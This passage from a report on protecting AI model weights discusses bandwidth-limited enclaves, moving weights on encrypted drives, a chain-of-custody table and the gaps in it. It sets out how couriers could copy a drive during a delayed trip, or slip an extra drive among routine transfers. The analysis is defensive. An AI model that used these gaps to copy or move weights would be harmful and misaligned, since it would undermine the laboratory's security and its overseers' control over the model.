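A limit strict enough to stop a thief also stops the laboratory from moving its own models. If clusters A and B were separate Weight Enclaves with a limit of 1 megabit per second, the file for Lind's test would take three months to arrive. The draft's solution is to move larger files on encrypted physical media. A person who carries a one-terabyte drive through a door in one minute moves data at an average of 133 gigabits per second. The device on the cable does not register this transfer, so the laboratory has to know who is moving the weights and why.

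The draft asks for "appropriate physical safeguards" without listing the records to keep. A laboratory could join the measures it already has into one chain, using the drive's serial number and a hash of the file:

| Step | Who or what acts | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Lind, through agent-5531 | Model, destination, purpose and delegation |
| Approval | A custodian and a second approver | Both signatures over the file's hash and the drive's serial number |
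| Writing | Signed copying program | Approval used, amount written and time |
| Departure | Two people in the vestibule | Both names, the serial number and exit time |
| Arrival | Two people at cluster B | Both names, the serial number and entry time |
| Loading | Accelerators in cluster B | Chip identities and a matching hash |
| Erasure | Two people | Serial number, method and time |

The journey is the weakest part of this chain. If the drive leaves at 14:00 for a two-hour trip and arrives at 17:40, the couriers have had an extra 100 minutes. A fast computer could copy the drive in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, and the hash would still match on arrival because copying does not change the original. Encryption protects the weights, provided that neither courier can obtain the key. The laboratory should give the key shares to people other than the couriers and have them released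 only after the drive arrives. The couriers then could not run the model from a copy alone, though a late arrival would still be a reason to question them and possibly to replace the key.

Frequent transfers would weaken the human checks. Thiergart and colleagues mention the speculative possibility of training one model in several places and synchronising the results daily by physical media. If two enclaves each sent the other one drive a day, the laboratory would handle 730 drives a year and need 1,460 approvals. A thief would then only have to make one extra drive look like the others. A fixed schedule would help, because the copying program could refuse any drive not on it and the custodians could spend their time on the exceptions.
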